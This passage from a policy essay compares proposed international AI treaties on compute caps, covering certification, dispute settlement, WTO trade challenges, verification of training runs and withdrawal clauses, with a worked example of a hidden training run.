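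The small number of developers makes a regulator's results harder to judge, however. A country with hundreds of banks should produce a steady flow of inspections, fines and prosecutions, and FATF's assessors can ask why if it does not. A country with three frontier developers may go years without penalising one. That could mean the companies behave well, or that the regulator depends on them for its expertise and does not want to offend them. Reviewers would have to look at other evidence, such as whether the regulator had ever delayed a release or found a problem that the company missed.

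Excluding military AI leaves another gap, because a government could take direct control of a project, call it a defence programme and remove it from review. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and hope that civilian regulation will first test some of the methods. That order is reasonable, but reviewers would at least need to know when a project had become a defence programme. Otherwise, a country could remove its most powerful model from review without their knowledge and still keep its certificate.

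### The pace of change

FATF's six-year rounds would be far too slow for checking technical limits on AI. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of a round would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ at the end, some 700 times less. A country could enforce the original threshold perfectly and still miss nearly every model it was meant to catch.

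Trager and colleagues answer that the slow and fast parts of the work can be separated. National regulators would deal with companies day to day, and the international organisation would revise its standards often and require members to adopt each revision quickly. Trager and colleagues think a private body or a public-private partnership might do this faster than a UN agency, though with somewhat less legitimacy.

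This is probably the right division. A regulator's legal powers, staff competence and independence from the companies change over years, so a periodic review can judge them, whereas the safety of a particular model may change in weeks. The certificate would need a faster procedure than FATF's, because an outdated one would keep markets open to a country whose regulator had stopped doing its job. ICAO's alerts about serious safety concerns are a possible template.

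## Dispute settlement for AI

A government that suspects a rival of conducting a single secret training run cannot wait for a periodic review of the rival's regulator. Someone has to establish whether the run took place, decide whether it broke the agreement, and order the rival to stop. The most detailed draft AI treaties assign these tasks to a political council, while others do not assign them to anyone.

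### A complaint to the Executive Council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has proposed the fullest procedure for settling AI disputes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep anyone from building one, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

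A party that suspects another first notifies that party, the Executive Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. The suspected party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to step in, and can request a challenge inspection. The Council may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

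Once the Council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host and the complainant must both accept the inspectors. No country has to allow more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, tell the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. It has no deadline for any of these decisions.

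The draft counts any unauthorised run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. This removes a common obstacle, because the parties need not agree that a violation was intentional.

Disputes about definitions would remain. The agreement allows only 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that existed before it. Suppose a company replaces half the parts of such a model and trains the result with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would be lawful with approval if the result counts as a new model, but prohibited if it counts as the old one. The technical body can revise definitions, but any Council member can veto the revision.

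The International Court of Justice is mentioned only in the draft's commentary, not in its articles, in a passage about the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed much of the procedure. A case would therefore need a separate basis for the Court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its general consent to that jurisdiction in 1985 and the People's Republic of China has never given it, so neither could bring a case against the other without that country's agreement.

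### When the accused sits on the Council

The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It needs consensus to approve an inspection or take any other positive step, and no rule excludes a member from a decision about its own conduct. If China accuses the United States, the United States can therefore block the inspection, the finding and the penalty. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

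Other countries would have less protection. If the two powers agreed that Brazil had broken the rules, they could order it to surrender its chips, and Brazil would have no vote. If Brazil accused China, China would help decide whether to investigate.

American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a declared run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it can start, so a disagreement stops the run. But when one power suspects the other of an undeclared run, a disagreement stops the inspection. The rules are therefore stricter with a government that reports its plans than with one that hides them.

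Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely largely on their own intelligence gathering. Each would receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered, and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. This arrangement is closer to Cold War arms control than to a court. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, a standing American-Soviet commission discussed suspected breaches but could settle them only by agreement. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted from 1983 to 1989, but it did limited harm because the radar never came into operation. A dispute that long over AI could do more harm, because a trained model is ready to use almost immediately.

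*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a Council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected governments. A majority can approve an inspection or find a violation, so the United States or China could block either decision only if seven other members also withheld their votes. That is possible for a country with many allies, but much harder than casting a veto.

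The larger Council is fairer, but the two powers are less likely to accept it. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member Council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and they are probably right that no cap could work without both countries. A small change would fix much of the problem. The Council could keep two members, but an inspection would go ahead unless both voted to stop it. The yearly limit would guard against harassment. Inspections would give the Council some facts, though it might still deadlock over what they meant.

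### Protective action

Both drafts allow a party to act alone. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone, including a country outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or about to start may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and come after sanctions and diplomacy unless there is no time. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

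The Council reviews each action afterwards, but under Scher and colleagues' version an attacker with a seat could block an adverse finding. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, China's promise not to retaliate would depend on whether the strike was justified, and the only body able to decide that would include the United States. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before they attacked, but the Council might never rule on a dispute between the two founding members.

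They argue that the threat exists anyway, since states have attacked one another's weapons programmes without any such clause, and that writing it down makes deterrence clearer and sets some limits. That is reasonable, but the legal basis is weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter prevails over other treaties. The agreement also could not remove the rights of a country that never signed it.

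Mistaken suspicions are a more practical worry. Suppose the world has 500 lawful data centres and two secret ones, and intelligence services flag 90 per cent of secret sites and 1 per cent of lawful ones. On average they would flag five lawful sites and 1.8 secret ones, so only about a quarter of their suspicions would be right. An inspection could clear the lawful sites within days. Without one, a government has to choose between doing nothing and attacking a site that is probably lawful.

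### Drafts that leave disputes open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under its article on disputes, the parties must consult and settle the matter by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including arbitration or court proceedings if both sides agree. Governments must also report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They must negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency, but until it exists, nobody can rule on a breach unless both sides agree.

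The treaty could very soon need a ruling on what counts as FLOP. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A government could argue that a very large 8-bit training run used almost no FLOP as the treaty defines them. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

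*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty, which allows large training runs if they pass safety audits. Public AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, test models during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it was not, the government concerned would have to pause the project. The paper suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but it leaves enforcement to the states and includes no procedure for complaints.

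The lack of a procedure for settling disputes matters more in a conditional treaty than under a flat cap. An institute may be able to test only its own country's models in depth, because outsiders lack the security clearance. If the American institute approved an American model and the Chinese institute thought it dangerous, the treaty would provide no way to resolve the disagreement.

Governments have been just as cautious. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, parties in dispute must negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice, including the convention's conference of the parties.

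The strongest support for binding settlement comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is based in Beijing, and Chinese institutions did most of the drafting, with a Cambridge researcher as co-leader. The report cites the WTO's "binding arbitration" as a model. It calls for efficient, authoritative procedures to settle disputes about AI, and for joint emergency powers to suspend risky experiments and halt the release of models.

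The report does not explain who would appoint the arbitrators or what they could order. It would open the procedure to companies, researchers and the public as well as governments, although the WTO hears only cases between governments. It also presents the WTO as a working system and does not mention that its appeal court is disabled. The report is not Chinese policy, and China's own record on binding settlement is mixed, since it has joined the WTO's substitute for appeals but rejected the South China Sea award. Still, the report suggests that binding settlement of AI disputes has some support among Chinese experts.

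| Draft | Who hears a complaint | Can the accused block a finding? | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Council of the United States and China | Yes, if it is on the Council | 12 months, and surrender of chip clusters |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Council of 15, by majority | Not alone | 12 months, and surrender of chip clusters |
| Miotti | Nobody, unless both sides agree on someone | Yes | Six months |
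| Scholefield and colleagues | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| World Internet Conference | Arbitrators, with no details | Apparently not | Not addressed |

### How trade law might judge an AI import ban

A WTO member that lacked certification under Trager and colleagues' plan could challenge the plan's import ban at the WTO, because an agreement it had not joined could not cancel its trading rights. WTO rules generally forbid import bans and treating one member's goods worse than similar goods from another. The AI ban would probably break both rules, so the case would depend on whether an exception applied.

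The closest precedent is a World Trade Organization dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. The United States had required essentially the same programme that American fishermen followed, and had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. It then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a real effort to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

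A country can therefore make imports depend on how the exporting country regulates, if it applies this condition flexibly and even-handedly. An AI-related import ban would probably rely on the exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. A panel would consider how much the ban contributed to safety and whether a milder measure would work as well. Blocking a dangerous model from an unregulated developer could pass this test. Blocking a washing machine because an uncertified model helped to design it would be much harder to justify, since the machine is harmless and a safety label or a ban on the model might achieve the same aim.

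The plan's weakest legal point is its rule that a certified country must itself shut out uncertified suppliers. A country with an excellent regulator and safe developers would lose its certificate if it kept buying chips and software from an uncertified neighbour, even though its own models were as safe as anyone's. A panel might well call that arbitrary discrimination. The group could defend the rule, but it would need evidence that such purchases finance dangerous development.

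A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, so different rules apply to it. Each WTO member has listed the services it has opened to foreigners, so obligations would vary by country. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body held in 2005 that a complete ban counted as a quota of zero. It accepted that the United States could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but ruled against it on one point because it had not shown that it treated domestic betting on horse races the same way. Governments that banned foreign AI services would need to apply equal limits to their own developers.

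The certifying governments could also invoke the national security exception, but they would have to show an emergency in international relations or another of the circumstances it lists. One of these is action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would largely settle whether the exception applies. The governments could also ask the WTO for a waiver. Members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and have renewed it since. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice the WTO decides by consensus, and a large uncertified country would object.

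A government that lost a dispute about AI could keep its ban by appealing, because there is no working appeal court to hear the case. The complainant might then raise tariffs without authorisation, which would hurt exporters of unrelated goods such as cars or wheat. Negotiating a waiver before the ban began would be far safer than preparing a legal defence afterwards.

### One suspected training run, four procedures

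Suppose a government has hidden 4,000 H100 chips in a warehouse. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit training, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The government plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 37 days and passes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about seven. On day 10 a rival notices heat coming from the building and suspects a training run.

The 37-day figure applies only if the chips already exist, and a government that has to build a data centre first would need longer. The fastest large data centre so far, which the American company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, took about four months to build. It held 100,000 H100 chips, enough to pass the limit in roughly seven hours. Even if others noticed such a project when construction began, a dispute procedure could stop it in time only if it took less than about four months.

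If reviews take place every five years and the suspicion arises at a random point in the cycle, the next review is two and a half years away on average. In that time the suspect could build seven such data centres one after another. The review might embarrass the government, but it could not stop the run.

Under the WTO's time limits, a final ruling would take about 15 months, and actual cases last longer. Urgent cases have a quicker track, with 20 days for consultations and a target of three months for the panel. If setting up the panel took a month, the first ruling would come after about five months, well after the training run had ended.

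WTO panels cannot order a government to stop the disputed conduct while a case continues. The International Court of Justice can, and it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion 18 days after Ukraine sued in February 2022. Russia ignored the order. An AI panel with the same power and speed could at least have ruled on day 28, while the chips were still running.

WTO remedies would suit an AI agreement poorly because they do not penalise past conduct. A state accused of a prohibited training run could truthfully reply that it had stopped training, and keep the model. The agreement would have to make deleting or sealing the model part of compliance, and even then inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy survived.

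Of the four procedures, only a council with challenge inspections is quick enough to intervene before training ends. Under Scher and colleagues' deadlines, the suspected country must explain itself by day 15. If the Council met the next day and approved an inspection at once, inspectors could enter on day 17, with 20 days of training left. The run would already have passed the limit, but less than half of the planned training would be done. The procedure would still fail if either side delayed the choice of inspectors, or if the suspected country was the United States or China and used its veto.

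**Loss of certification.** The certifying body would ask whether the country's regulator was doing its job. At the FATF's pace, the country would have about a year to correct its faults before any listing, which is enough time to build three data centres. An emergency alert like ICAO's could shorten this to weeks. The penalty would be lost sales, which build up slowly. If the country exported 24 billion dollars' worth of AI products a year, it would lose 2 billion for each month without a certificate. A government that expected a lasting military advantage might accept that loss. It could also say that the warehouse was a defence project, which certification does not cover.

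| Procedure | Time from complaint to first decision | Four-month builds that would fit | Could it stop this run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year review | 30 months on average | 7 | No |
| WTO, normal limits | 15 months | Nearly 4 | No |
| WTO, urgent track without an appeal | About 5 months | 1 | No |
| Council with inspections | About a week, if nobody delays | 0 | Yes, unless a member vetoes it |
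| Certification at the FATF's pace | About 12 months | 3 | No |

Panels would be more useful for legal questions that can wait, such as whether a rebuilt model counts as new or how to count 8-bit operations. These questions will come up repeatedly, and a careful answer after a year would prevent later disputes. An agreement could assign inspectors the urgent task of finding out what is happening in a warehouse, and leave the interpretation of its terms to a panel.

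### What a panel could learn without seeing the model

Governments and companies will resist any procedure that exposes their training methods. But a compute cap limits the amount of compute used, and a panel can learn a good deal about that amount without seeing how a model works.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country gives the technical body a register of the location, type and number of chips in its clusters, and updates it at least every 90 days. A panel can use the register to calculate the most operations a site could have performed. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a site with 150 of them could not have exceeded 7.8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. If inspectors had confirmed the number of chips, the panel could conclude that the site did not break the 10²⁴ limit in that time. The 4,000 chips in the warehouse could have performed up to 2.6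 × 10²⁵ operations in 37 days, enough to break the limit, but they might have been used to answer customers' questions with an existing model.

Telling training from ordinary use is harder. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange data heavily, so a sealed meter on the network cables could help detect training without recording the data. A developer could also store sealed snapshots of a model during training. In a dispute, a trusted computer could repeat a few randomly chosen training steps and report only whether the results matched the developer's account. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify AI rules, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, but many of the technical ones have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

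Until then, someone has to inspect in person. For declared runs, Scher and colleagues propose letting the technical body examine the code and training data under supervision, but forbidding inspectors to remove any data or storage devices. A panel could work in a similar way. The two sides would agree on a short list of questions, such as whether the site had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP between two dates. An expert whom both accepted would examine the records and answer yes, no or cannot tell. The accuser would learn only these answers and would have to trust the expert.

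The panel also needs a rule for a government that refuses to cooperate. When Britain sued Albania over the mines that killed its sailors, the International Court of Justice gave Britain more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence lay. An AI panel could likewise allow more use of circumstantial evidence when a government refuses to cooperate, especially if that government has rejected several methods of protecting its secrets. It should not treat refusal alone as proof, because a military site may contain secrets unrelated to AI.

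Under the conditional treaty, the panel would have to judge whether a model was too dangerous, which is much harder than determining how many operations a site performed. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score, and that Britain's AI institute does not believe such tests can certify a system as safe. A panel could check whether an institute had run the required tests, had enough access to the model and acted on what it found, but it would be unwise for the panel to replace the institute's scientific judgement with its own.

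The burden of proof would decide many cases. Uncertainty would favour release if the accuser had to show that a model is dangerous, and a pause if the developer's government had to show that it is safe. Under the second rule, some models might never pass. If the treaty did not specify who bears the burden, the first panel would have to make that important choice.

### Leaving the agreement

A government that expects to lose a dispute may prefer to withdraw from the agreement. Miotti's proposal and the one by Scher and colleagues both use the "supreme interests" withdrawal clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government judges those interests for itself, so a panel would have little to review.

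Miotti's treaty requires a party to give six months' notice and a statement of reasons before withdrawing. xAI built its data centre in less time than that. Because the treaty forbids certain AI systems but does not cap the number of chips, a government could announce its withdrawal, build during the notice period, and start an enormous training run the day the withdrawal took effect. The other parties would have no right to stop the construction.

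Scher and colleagues close this gap by setting strict conditions for withdrawal. During 12 months' notice, the departing country must remove its monitored chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still take protective action against it. A government that left lawfully would lose most of its AI industry and could still be attacked, so it would do better to remain a member in name while cheating, or to leave without following the procedure.

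North Korea showed how little a notice period can achieve. In March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it had only the last day of the notice period left to serve. Other governments never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

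Scher and colleagues mention technical barriers, left out of their draft, for countries that fear a sudden withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches to permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. Chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working, or the largest clusters could be located in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would act faster than any court, but they would create a new kind of dispute. A government that wrongly switched off a rival's data centres would do enormous harm in seconds, and the rival would need a forum to hear its complaint.

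Under general treaty law, withdrawal does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. The International Court of Justice continued with Nicaragua's case against the United States after the United States had ended its general consent to be sued. An AI agreement could remove one reason to leave by stating that complaints about a country's conduct before it left will go ahead without it, and that inspectors will keep their access until the case ends. A government could still lock the inspectors out, but it could not claim that the agreement allowed this.
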